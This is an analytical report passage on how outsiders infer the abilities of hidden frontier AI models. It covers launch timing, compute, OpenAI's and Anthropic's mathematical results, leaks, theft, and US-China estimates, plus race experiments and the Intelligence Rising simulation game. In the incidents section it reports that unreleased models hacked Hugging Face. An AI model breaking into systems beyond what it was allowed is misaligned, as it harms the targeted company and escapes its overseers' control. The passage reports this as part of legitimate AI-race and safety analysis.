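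A developer whose launch was just overshadowed will probably notice the rival responsible and forget the rivals that did nothing. It may then overestimate how often rivals have something ready. Suppose a rival has a finished model in reserve 20% of the time and always uses it to answer a launch. Suppose also that when it has no reserve, it can still answer 27% of launches by bringing its next release forward by ten days. If it answers a launch quickly, the chance that it had a reserve rises from 20% to 48%. If it can bring releases forward by 20 days, the chance rises to only 31%.

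Simultaneous launches can mislead both sides. On 5 February 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI could each see that the other had a model ready. If each had concluded that the other was holding back finished models, both might have been wrong.

The belief that rivals hold models in reserve could become true, however. If a developer expects a rival to respond to its launch within days and draw attention away, it has a reason to hold back a second model for the following week. It also has a reason to keep something ready for the rival's next launch. Quick responses then become more common, which gives other developers more reason to build reserves of their own.

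Holding models back to time launches against rivals should create only a small gap between private and public capabilities, because rivals launch so often. If one rival launches ten times a year at random, a developer that waits for the rival's next launch will wait about 36 days on average. If capabilities improve by 15 ECI points a year, that wait amounts to 1.5 points of hidden capability. With three such rivals, the wait falls to 12 days and the hidden capability to about 0.5 points. By comparison, Mythos Preview was about 8 points ahead of Anthropic's best public model. A developer could wait longer for a rival's most important launch, but it would lose more sales, and its own model might no longer be impressive by then.

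No developer appears to have admitted to holding back a finished model just to answer a rival. But if a developer is determined to answer every launch, holding a model in reserve is probably safer for everyone else than rushing one out, because the developer can finish testing it before it's needed.

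## What outsiders can infer about hidden models

A rival can infer little about a hidden model from launch dates, so it has to look for other evidence. Most of that evidence establishes only a minimum level of capability. To establish a maximum, the rival needs to know that the model failed at a task or that its developer lacked the means to build anything stronger.

### Trends and computing power

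The easiest method is to extend the trend of a developer's public models. A rival takes the latest model's score, adds the progress it expects since the launch, and adds a little more for the time the model spent inside the company before release. Claude Opus 4.6 came out on 5 February 2026 and scored about 153 on Anthropic's version of the ECI. A rival that assumed progress of 15 points a year and a three-month release lag would have put Anthropic's best model at about 159 by 7 April, when the company announced Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview scored about 161. Without the lag, the rival's estimate would have been 155.5, which is too low by more than four months of progress.

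The method overestimates a developer whose progress stalls. For example, anyone who extended Google's trend through the summer of 2026 may have credited the company with a model it didn't have, because Gemini 3.5 Pro never came out.

A developer's chips limit how much computation it can use to train a hidden model. The computation in a training run is N × s × u × t, where N is the number of chips, s is the number of operations each chip can perform per second, u is the share of that speed the developer achieves, and t is the length of the run in seconds. For example, 100,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second would perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days at 40% of full speed. Outsiders can use chip sales or photographs to estimate how many chips a developer has, but they have to guess how many it uses for training.

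Inferring capability from computation is much less reliable. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, about 86 times as many as the Chinese developer Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5. Yet Kimi K2.5, which came out six months later, scored 148.2 on the ECI and Grok 4 scored 147.4. Epoch AI calls its Grok figure speculative, but even if it is ten times too high, xAI would still have used more than eight times as much computation as Moonshot. Moonshot had newer methods, and perhaps other companies' models to learn from. Epoch AI gives no estimate of training computation for most of the recent closed American models.

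### OpenAI's mathematical results

Outsiders can check published research. Mathematical proofs are especially useful because anyone with enough expertise can verify them without access to the model that produced them.

OpenAI's unreleased model solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, according to three former medallists who graded its answers for the company. The official graders gave Google DeepMind's system the same score. The results showed rivals a minimum level of ability for each system and a sign of its limits, since both failed on the sixth problem. But the Olympiad is a contest for high-school students and its problems have known answers, so the scores are limited evidence of how either system would do on unsolved problems.

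On 6 October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced new results on open problems from an internal frontier model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the 722 manuscripts covered 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation in which OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems. OpenAI had claimed some of the results earlier without supporting evidence. In September, it said that a model had solved more than 100 long-standing problems in less than a month of training, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. Rivals could at least conclude that the model was new and perhaps still improving.

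Experts have checked only part of this work. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of errors less than a day after releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), and later corrected others. About 42% of the main results have proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

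The average result took as much computation as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. This suggests that the model could do research mathematics in bulk with little computation per result, but the average may leave out failed attempts. If OpenAI used that much computation on each of the 4,000 problems, it used the equivalent of about 32 hours for every family of results it published.

OpenAI did not publish its prompts or name the model, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Sutherland wants the company to publish the problems its model failed to solve, which number in the thousands. If there are at least 2,000 of these, the model solved at most about half of the problems it tried.

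If a developer publishes only the problems its model solved, a rival can easily misjudge its own position. Suppose two equally good models each solve 1,000 of the 4,000 problems, and 600 of these are the same. The second developer tests its model on the 1,000 problems the first one published, and it solves only 600. The developer concludes that it is far behind, and never learns that its model can solve 400 problems the first model couldn't. The comparison would be even less fair if OpenAI's model chose some of the problems itself, as several mathematicians suspect.

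An impressive result can also depend heavily on the effort put into it. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to a version of the Navier–Stokes problem. The problem concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. OpenAI reportedly spent millions of dollars and used 10,000 AI agents, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). It started after hearing that other researchers were close to a solution. Two of them, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, had been working with Claude and OpenAI's Codex, and Buckmaster said that OpenAI used the same approach. OpenAI denies accusations that it used their unpublished work. Either way, if two mathematicians were close to a solution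 with other tools, the result is weaker evidence that the hidden model was far ahead of those tools.

Alpöge wrote that OpenAI's earlier published work had shown him that Navier–Stokes "was going to fall", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*.

Rivals learn less when a developer announces a result but withholds the proof. On 26 October, OpenAI claimed to have proved the existence part of another Millennium problem, on the Yang–Mills theory that underlies particle physics. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reported that the company gave the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists but not to the public. The blog post *Secret Unified Physics Slop* quotes OpenAI as saying that the model produced the proof on 9 September, 47 days before the announcement. The committee released the manuscript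 about a month after the announcement. A second post, *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, disputed OpenAI's claim that the work included a completed version of the Standard Model, because the construction has no Higgs field. If that criticism is right, believing the October announcement would have led a rival to overestimate the model for at least a month.

Even a proof in Lean can mislead readers who don't check what it proves. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that OpenAI's Lean code for Navier–Stokes did not match the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, but a different one from the paper's.

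### The Riemann hypothesis

In August 2026, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* described an attempt by an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about where the zeta function equals zero. These zeros are closely connected to how often prime numbers occur. The model failed to prove the hypothesis, but it raised the known minimum share of zeros that satisfy it from 41.6% to 67.2%. Anthropic did not expect the same techniques to lead to a full proof.

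This was unusually good evidence for a rival, because Anthropic reported a failure as well as a success. But the limit it set lasted only 102 days, until 20 November, when Alpöge released a proof of the whole hypothesis, which he had found with Claude. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* noted that his announcement did not say which version he had used. Mills identified it as an unreleased research version.

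The proof is almost certainly valid. It was 17 million lines of Lean code, and a day later the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that it proved the statement of the hypothesis that experts had already vetted, and several proof checkers, some written by third parties in other programming languages, accepted every step. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published two shorter versions, one only about 76,000 lines long. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo finished checking that version the next day and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

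Official recognition will take much longer. The Clay Mathematics Institute still listed the problem as unsolved when IlSoftware.it's *Una delle prove matematiche più importanti di sempre passa il controllo* reported on the checks. The institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Few mathematicians, if any, understand the argument yet, and Alpöge has said he hasn't mastered all of it.

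It's also unclear how much of the achievement belongs to the model. Alpöge steered the research towards a promising approach, and wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", as quoted in the Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*. A rival can't tell from the proof whether, between August and November, Anthropic trained a better model, Anthropic spent more on computation, or Alpöge simply had a better idea.

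Most outsiders had not expected a proof so soon. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that superforecasters, people with excellent prediction records, had given only a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. The mathematician Terence Tao had speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Extrapolation had clearly underestimated the hidden models' ability in mathematics. However, mathematicians are also examining a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. If it is correct, a person could solve the problem unaided, and solving it required less of Claude than it first seemed.

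### From mathematics to other abilities

A model that can prove the Riemann hypothesis is not necessarily good at anything else. Understanding AI suggests that AI models might solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Mathematics suits AI training unusually well because a computer can check a Lean proof and reward the model immediately, which it can't do for a business plan.

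Developers also choose which results to publish, presumably from the fields where their models are strongest. A rival should therefore expect a hidden model to be less impressive overall than in its published results. For example, Mythos Preview's lead looked much larger in Epoch AI's cybersecurity comparison than across benchmarks in general. Epoch's database lists another unreleased system, Google DeepMind's AI Co-Mathematician, without an ECI score.

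Mathematical ability might matter most to a rival if it speeds up AI research. According to Understanding AI, proving the hypothesis seems similar to the mathematical optimisation that improves AI models, so the proof could be a sign of faster progress to come, but nobody knows whether it is. The safety advocate Eliezer Yudkowsky saw the proof as the obvious early warning of dangerously advanced AI. A rival would learn more from evidence that the model had improved a training method, but developers have much more reason to hide that evidence than a proof.

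### Leaks and departing staff

Insiders know about abilities that developers have never made public. Mills's sources gave no scores, but the article states that the companies' internal models did not yet far surpass human intellect in virtually every field. This sets a rough upper limit on the models' abilities but still leaves enormous room for hidden capability.

Leaks probably make hidden models look stronger than they are. People talk about the results that shocked them, and reporters have little reason to write about a model that performed as expected. Several sources may also have heard about the same event from one colleague, so a report based on two dozen sources can rest on far fewer independent observations.

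An employee who moves to a rival brings more reliable knowledge, but it goes out of date. If internal models have kept to the trend of 15 points a year, someone who left six months ago remembers models about 7.5 points below the current ones. Former employees often know more about methods than about current test scores. Their knowledge of failed experiments could be especially valuable, because it shows a rival which ideas to avoid.

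Outside experts can also learn of a result early. *Secret Unified Physics Slop* points out that some people at a physics meeting in October must have known what OpenAI was about to announce but couldn't talk about it.

### Incidents, reports and filings

Accidents can reveal models that their developers have not announced. According to Mills, unreleased models were responsible for the hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. Rivals could infer from the incident that at least one such model existed and could break into a real company's systems. They could infer little about how capable the model was, because an attack's success also depends on the target's defences and on how many copies of the model take part. A developer without incidents could still be ahead, since a more capable model might have done no harm.

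Risk reports, such as the one that disclosed Model 2, cover more than a single event and often include test scores. But a rival can treat a report as an upper limit on the developer's capabilities at the report's cut-off date only if the rival trusts the developer to have mentioned its strongest model.

Officials can learn about hidden models from confidential filings, but rivals learn almost nothing from them. California's SB 53 requires developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law exempts these filings from public records requests, though the office will publish anonymised summaries of incidents. Under the European Union's code of practice,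 developers report a model's risks to the European Commission's AI Office mainly when they put the model on the market, so the office may never receive a report on a model that stays internal.

Neither arrangement gives officials a capability score they can compare across companies. Even if a developer describes its risks honestly, officials may still not know which company has the strongest model.

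### Theft as a way of learning

A thief who takes a model's weights can run every test that the developer can. Stolen weights are the only source that gives an outsider both a lower bound and something close to an upper bound on the model's capabilities. The thief can also use the model, so the theft closes the gap with the developer as well as revealing it. Acharya and Delaney warn that a security failure could also affect later generations, because internal models help to build their successors.

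The known thefts yielded much less than this. The New York Times reported that in early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its technology from employees' discussions, but did not reach the systems where the company builds its models. In 2024, US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with stealing more than 500 confidential files, mostly about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres. Both cases concerned methods and equipment, which would not have let a rival measure a hidden model.

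Successful thefts may remain secret, and an intelligence service that had stolen a model would try to keep it that way. It might not even tell its own country's developers, who would then go on guessing about a model their government had already tested. A stolen model also shows only what its developer could do at the time of the theft, and the thief may not know whether the developer has since trained something better.

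### How the United States and China estimate each other

Chinese developers publish the weights of most of their strongest models, so foreign governments can download and test them in private. In September 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model beat the DeepSeek models on almost all of the benchmarks. CAISI later scored DeepSeek's V4 Pro at 46% on the ARC-AGI-2 visual puzzles, compared with 63% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 79% for GPT-5.5. The puzzles' organisers had scored both American models about six points higher, so an analyst who combined their American scores with CAISI's Chinese score would have exaggerated the gap.

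The UK AI Security Institute, relying on outside data, said in December 2025 that open models were four to eight months behind closed ones. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months, or 8 ECI points. At the usual rate of 15 points a year, however, 8 points is more than six months of progress. One reason for the mismatch may be that progress comes in jumps. A strong new closed model can immediately widen the gap in points, even if closed models were at the open models' level quite recently.

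The lag also varies by model. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, which Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier. Epoch's interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3 and overlaps with GPT-5.5's, so single comparisons are unreliable. The averages could also be too favourable to open models if their developers prepare more carefully for well-known public tests than for ordinary work.

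American companies release some open models and Chinese companies keep some closed, so open models and Chinese models are different groups. The distinction makes little difference in Epoch's data. Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max scored 150.2, slightly less than the open Kimi K2.6.

None of these tests covers hidden models. The gap between the best hidden American and Chinese models is the public gap, plus what the Americans are hiding, minus what the Chinese are hiding. If the public gap is 8 points, the Americans are hiding 1 to 6 points, and the Chinese are hiding 0 to 4, then the true gap is 5 to 14 points, or four to eleven months of progress. An American official and a Chinese one could each choose the end of that range that worried them more without contradicting Epoch.

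Chinese observers have a harder task in one respect, because they can't download the leading American models. Several American companies also don't offer their services in China, so Chinese developers have to test those companies' models through intermediaries. But American companies publish a lot about their internal models, while Chinese companies publish very little. At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Tang Jie, the founder of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, warned that the gap with the United States might be widening. Justin Lin, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, thought it less than 20% likely that a Chinese company would overtake the leading American ones within three to five years. Both men's companies would have benefited from more chips and state support, so their pessimism may have been partly tactical.

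American estimates of China rely heavily on chips, because the United States restricts their export. In June 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, a senior US Commerce Department official, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. That figure excludes smuggled chips and those that Chinese companies rent abroad. Figures for a single company can also differ widely. DeepSeek said it trained its V3 model on 2,048 chips, while the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that the company had access to about 50,000. Both could be true, since the first figure is for one training run and the second is for everything the company could use.

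Intelligence agencies presumably know more from intercepted messages and human sources, but they have published almost none of it. The US intelligence community's 2025 annual threat assessment said that China aimed to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030. But a country's aims are weak evidence of what it has built, as the missile gap showed.

### Overestimates and underestimates of China

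Western observers have both overestimated and underestimated China's progress in AI. In 2017, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted that China would catch up with the United States by 2020 and be ahead by 2025. According to Epoch's figures, China's best released models were still behind in 2026. By May 2024, Schmidt thought the United States was two or three years ahead. OpenAI previewed its o1 reasoning model that September, and DeepSeek's R1 matched it on several benchmarks about four months later.

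Schmidt was first too quick to expect China to take the lead, and then underestimated how fast it would follow. One man's forecasts are only an illustration, but the record of released models supports the distinction between leading and following fairly well. Chinese developers have usually matched American models within months, not years, but they have not yet held a clear lead on the ECI. Observers will overestimate China if they treat every quick imitation as a sign that it is about to overtake, and will probably underestimate it if they rely on chip counts alone.

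Outsiders can infer little about hidden Chinese models from this evidence. Observers discovered the 2024 underestimate because DeepSeek released R1 and anyone could test it. If a Chinese developer had kept a similar model internal, Western observers might still be making the same mistake. An overestimate would be even harder to correct, because no test of a released model can show that a stronger hidden one doesn't exist.

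### Models that only governments hold

There is no public evidence that any government has trained its own frontier model. The known government models are versions of commercial ones. In June 2025, Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for US national security agencies. These models refuse fewer requests involving classified material. That year, OpenAI arranged to run one of its reasoning models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, and the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to China's military had adapted one of Meta's open models.

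These cases suggest that governments mostly get different permissions than the public does, rather than a more capable underlying model. But an agency could make a commercial model much better in one field by training it further on secret data, such as undisclosed software flaws. Officials can also see some models early, as CAISI did with GPT-5.6. A rival state could reasonably assume that the US government can use whatever American companies are willing to show it, though nobody outside knows how much that is.

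The home government may not know either. In 2025, Acharya and Delaney wrote that policymakers, like the public, cannot see the dangers of internal models.

A state that wanted to train a frontier model in secret would need many chips and a lot of power. Satellite images would probably reveal a new data center of that size, but they couldn't show whose model was running in an existing commercial one. The lack of evidence for a secret government model is therefore a reason to think it unlikely, but not enough to rule it out.

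### Comparing the sources

The delays and errors below are rough judgements based on the cases above. For published results, they range from those for the Riemann proof, which Alpöge released five days after telling Anthropic's chief executive about it, to those for the Yang–Mills claim.

| Source | What it bounds | Typical delay | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark trends | Neither end; gives a central estimate | None | Too low after a jump, too high if the developer is stuck |
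| Computing capacity | Maximum size of a training run | Months | Too high if the chips serve customers, too low if some are hidden or methods improve |
| Published research | Minimum in one field | Five days to seven weeks | Too high for general ability |
| Leaks | Existence, and a vague minimum | Days to months | Usually too high |
| Former staff | Capability and methods when they left | Months | Too low as their knowledge ages |
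| Security incidents | Minimum for the ability involved | Days to weeks | Either way, depending on the target's defences |
| Risk reports | Best disclosed model at the cut-off date | One to seven months | Too low as new models appear |
| Confidential filings | Risks known to officials; almost nothing for rivals | Up to three months | Unknown without independent checks |
| Theft of weights | Nearly everything that version can do | Time since the theft | Too low once a better model exists |
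| Tests of released foreign models | Minimum for that country | The release lag | Too low for hidden models |

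## Experiments, simulation games and interviews

A competitor that can only estimate a range for its rival's hidden lead must still decide how hard to race. Researchers have watched volunteers make similar decisions in experiments and role-playing games.

### A race between rivals who could see each other

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), people recruited online played in pairs, each as a company developing a new technology. In every round, each player chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round, averaging nine rounds.

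The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 each. Both players also earned points in each round: 1 each if both chose Safe, 2 each if both chose Unsafe, and, if they differed, 2.4 for the player who chose Unsafe and 0.6 for the player who chose Safe. Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The risk of a setback was proportional to the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

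Fernández Domingos and Han registered two hypotheses in advance, and neither was supported. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but players in both groups chose Unsafe about 56% of the time. They also expected a separate gambling task to predict who would take risks in the race, but it did not. In the 10% group, which they added later, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time. That group is hard to compare with the others because 69% of its members were South African, versus 23% of the 60% group.

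The rules of the race may explain why the level of risk mattered so little. The table shows the average points a player would earn over nine rounds against a rival who always chose Safe.

| Maximum risk | Always Safe | One Unsafe choice | Always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 103 | 49 |
| 90% | 59 | 99 | 12 |

A single Unsafe choice puts the player half a step ahead, which is enough to win, so the race is perfectly decisive in the terms of the formal models. That choice adds only a ninth of the maximum risk, so the temptation to choose Unsafe once against a careful rival is almost as strong when the maximum risk is 90% as when it is 10%.

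Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 choices by 338 participants. Players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. In the most detailed regressions the coefficient is about 0.6, which would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to roughly 65%. In the type of regression they had preregistered, the coefficient is 0.28 and just short of significance at the usual 5% level (p = 0.057). That regression accounts for some pairs taking more risks than others throughout, so part of the larger figure may reflect differences between pairs.

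The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title implies. When both players had just chosen Safe, the player who was behind was more likely to choose Unsafe next, but this result is significant in only one of the two most detailed regressions. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates show the opposite, with those further ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again. It is also hard to separate the effect of position from habit, because a player can get ahead in this race only by choosing Unsafe more often than the opponent.

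The experiment is therefore better evidence that people copy a rival's risk-taking than that they panic when they fall behind. Neither finding shows how people respond to hidden capabilities, because players could see their opponent's last choice, earnings, risk and progress. Hiding this information might make players more fearful, but it would also stop them from copying a rival's recklessness or restraint.

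### Contests that hide a rival's progress

Economists have studied races in the laboratory for decades, though often in experiments where rivals can see each other's progress. In *Racing with uncertainty*, Zizzo (2002) tested a well-known patent race model of this kind, which predicts that the leader will invest more than the follower. In the experiment, leaders invested no more than followers who were close behind.

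Mostagir, Chen and Yeckehzaare hid players' progress in the experiment reported in *Information Provision in Dynamic Contests*. They gave pairs of players two puzzles to solve in order. Each puzzle required fitting enough valuable items into a knapsack with a weight limit. The first player to solve both won a prize, and either could quit at any time and take another reward instead. In some groups, the first puzzle had a 20% or 40% chance of being unsolvable, while the second always had a solution.

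Some players learned immediately when their opponent solved the first puzzle. Others learned nothing until the contest was over, and a third group knew they would get the news at a set time. When the first puzzle certainly had a solution, players tended to quit once they learned they were behind, but kept going if they had no such news.

This is the discouragement effect. A player who couldn't see the opponent but assumed the opponent was already ahead would have had the same reason to quit as a player who knew it, so the players who carried on probably did not make this worst-case assumption.

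Secrecy had a different effect when the first puzzle might be impossible. Players who knew nothing about their opponent then quit much more often, apparently because they had no sign that the puzzle could be solved. A well-timed delay in news about the opponent worked best, because it gave players a reason to wait and they didn't know in the meantime whether they were behind. However, Mostagir and colleagues found no evidence that an opponent's success encouraged the player who was behind, even though it proved that the first puzzle had a solution. If AI developers behave the same way, a rival's breakthrough might spur them on less than people expect.

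*Experimenting with Contests for Experimentation* (Deck and Kimbrough, 2017) tested a theory by Halac, Kartik and Liu (2017) about when to reveal the results of innovation contests. The 56 participants, mostly students in Alaska, could choose twice between keeping $6 and drawing a chip from a bag. A green chip counted as an innovation and could win up to $40, but there was a 20% chance that the bag contained no green chips.

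Seeing a rival fail can be discouraging in such a contest. Suppose that half the chips in a good bag are green. A player who draws a black chip should lower the chance that the bag is good from 80% to 67%, and then to 50% on learning that the rival also drew a black chip. But the player also learns that nobody has claimed the prize, which is a reason to keep trying. According to the theory, this encouragement should make public results better than private ones at promoting innovation when the first winner takes everything. In the experiment, private results led to more innovation, both when the first winner took everything and when successful players shared the prize.

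Hudja, Roberson and Rosokha (2025) studied contests in which players pay for each attempt and the best result at the deadline wins. In theory, a public leaderboard can reduce both the number of attempts and the quality of the winning result, and their laboratory results largely agreed. Not every experiment supports keeping standings secret, though. In a tournament of addition tasks described by Mostagir and colleagues, people kept working after learning that they were behind.

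On the whole, people in these contests tried harder or for longer when they couldn't see their rivals. This supports the idea that hidden models keep a race going, but not for the reason given in the worst-case argument. Players carried on because they hadn't heard discouraging news, and there is little sign that they imagined an especially strong opponent. None of these contests let players gain speed by giving up safety, and extra effort on a task such as a knapsack puzzle endangered no one.

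### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to combine hidden progress with a choice about safety. An experimenter could run one by changing only what players see in the race designed by Fernández Domingos and Han. One group would see the rival's progress every round, another would see it three rounds late, and a third only at the end. Because choosing Unsafe moves a player half a step further per round than choosing Safe, a three-round delay leaves the rival's position uncertain by 1.5 steps, and nine hidden rounds leave it uncertain by 4.5.

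The experimenter would also have to hide the earnings from each round, because a player who chose Safe and earned 0.6 points instead of 1 would know the rival had chosen Unsafe. An 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one between the 10% group and the others would require about 140 people per group, and probably more because partners influence each other.

If the third group chose Unsafe most often, its members might have assumed the worst, or they might have realised that their rivals couldn't see an Unsafe choice and respond to it. To separate these explanations, the experimenter could use a computer rival that always chooses Safe but has a secret head start. Participants would know the rival's strategy and the possible head starts, but not which one it has.

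The table shows what different players would do if such a race lasted exactly nine rounds, the maximum risk was 90% and the other payoffs stayed the same.

| Possible head start | Unsafe choices that earn most on average | Unsafe choices needed to match the strongest possible rival |
|---|---|---|
| Equally likely to be anywhere from 1 to 3 steps | 5 | 6 |
| Equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 4 steps | 5 | 8 |
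| 90% likely to be from 0 to 2 steps, 10% likely to be from 2 to 4 | 4 | 8 |

The first two ranges have the same average, so a player who weighs the odds would choose Unsafe five times in both cases. A player who prepares for the strongest possible rival would choose it six times in the first case and eight in the second. In the third case, a large head start is possible but unlikely. The player who weighs the odds would take less risk than before, while the one who prepares for the strongest rival would still choose Unsafe eight times. A discouraged player might give up and choose Safe throughout.

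The experimenter could also ask participants for their lowest, best and highest guesses of the rival's position, and see which guess their choices followed. In another version, a setback could wipe out both players' earnings, since a serious AI accident might harm more than the company responsible. People playing for £2 may behave differently from executives or generals, but an experiment could at least show whether worst-case racing occurs when other explanations have been ruled out.

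### Secrecy and theft in Intelligence Rising

Some role-playing games already let players hide their progress and cut back on safety, though without the controls of an experiment. In *Intelligence Rising*, a tabletop exercise, teams play the American and Chinese governments and leading technology companies. They race to develop AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Each turn, teams commit to their actions before seeing what the others have done, and they can keep their policies or research secret.

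*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. The theft of model weights or algorithmic secrets was among the most common events in all of them. The thefts were often secret, and the victims frequently discovered late in the game that they might have lost everything they had worked for. These players had underestimated their rivals, and would presumably have spent more on security if they had assumed the worst from the start.

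Players also deceived each other in most games. For example, a company might sign a treaty promising not to advance AI capabilities and then keep advancing them in secret. Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly, and teams often broke those agreements. The formal model of deployment lags describes the same danger, that a firm can build a lead before its rival finds out it has cheated.

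Even when all research was public, the technology companies almost always raced. In quite a few games, a team that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from reaching the most advanced AI. Teams learned about the leader's progress from public research as well as from spying, so better information could provoke an attack.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues noticed that building up military power could be less destabilising than building up cyber power. They suggested this may be because teams inevitably build armies in public but can develop cyber capabilities in secret. But they also thought players saw cyberattacks as breaking fewer norms, which could explain the difference even if secrecy played no role.

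Perhaps the most worrying result is that no team ever delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of imminent safety concerns. The facilitators explicitly offered this choice in almost every game, and many players knew a lot about AI safety.

All this is weaker evidence than one might expect from 43 games. The three facilitators helped design the game, decided the results of players' actions, often with dice, and wrote the paper with a colleague. They filled out record forms for only 17 games. The forms covered events and themes but not what each team believed about its rivals, so they can't show how often teams overestimated one another. The rules also gave teams cyber power and secret actions, which must explain some of the theft. There was no version without secrecy for comparison.

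### What AI researchers expected companies to keep

Players in a game may be quicker to hide things than real companies are. In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (published March 2026), asking whether companies would release models that could meaningfully speed up AI research.

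Of the 20 researchers who gave a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected public release, and six gave mixed answers, such as that it would depend on the company. The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, 17 of 25, but for the broader claim that companies or governments will increasingly reserve advanced coding or research systems for internal use.

The table shows how many interviews included each reason. Some researchers saw reasons on both sides.

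| Reason | Favours | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Preserving a competitive advantage | Internal use | 12 |
| Limited computing power | Internal use | 10 |
| Keeping the capability from spreading | Internal use | 6 |
| Need for revenue and investment | Public release | 10 |
| Government intervention | Public release | 7 |
| Business model and company culture | Public release | 6 |
| Customers' expertise in other fields | Public release | 4 |
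| Difficulty of keeping secrets | Public release | 3 |

One researcher thought that $100,000 of computing power might do research worth $1 million in salaries. If so, selling access would be a better use of that computing power only if customers paid more than ten times its cost. A start-up founder replied, in effect, that companies can't think this way because they have to raise another $20 billion every year and show investors that revenue is growing.

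Some researchers' forecast that governments would force companies to make their models public looks less convincing after June 2026, when the US government instead restricted GPT-5.6 and Fable 5. Another researcher more accurately expected companies to keep their strongest models to themselves and sell cheaper ones distilled from them. Selling a weaker model earns money without giving rivals the strongest one to copy.

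The interviews are a poor guide to how common these opinions are. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and ten of those 25 came through personal contacts or recommendations. A single author identified the reasons in the transcripts, and Anthropic's Claude helped sort the answers into internal, public and mixed. The interviews also cover what companies would hide, not whether hiding it would make their rivals race harder.

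A professor from China told Field and colleagues that Chinese AI companies were "very application oriented" and mainly wanted to make money, and that people there doubted an intelligence explosion was possible. If that is still true, an American developer that suspects a secret Chinese project to automate AI research may be wrong about its rivals' goals as well as their progress. But this is one person's impression from 2025, and a Chinese company that changed its goals might not announce it.

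## How rivals and governments reacted when strong models came to light

When a hidden model comes to light, competitors learn more about it, so comparing their behaviour before and after is the closest thing to an experiment outside the laboratory. The comparison is rough because other events in the same weeks could also affect what they do. A change in behaviour is stronger evidence that the disclosure mattered if the people responsible for the change explained why they made it, or if they had earlier announced different plans.

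### DeepSeek's R1

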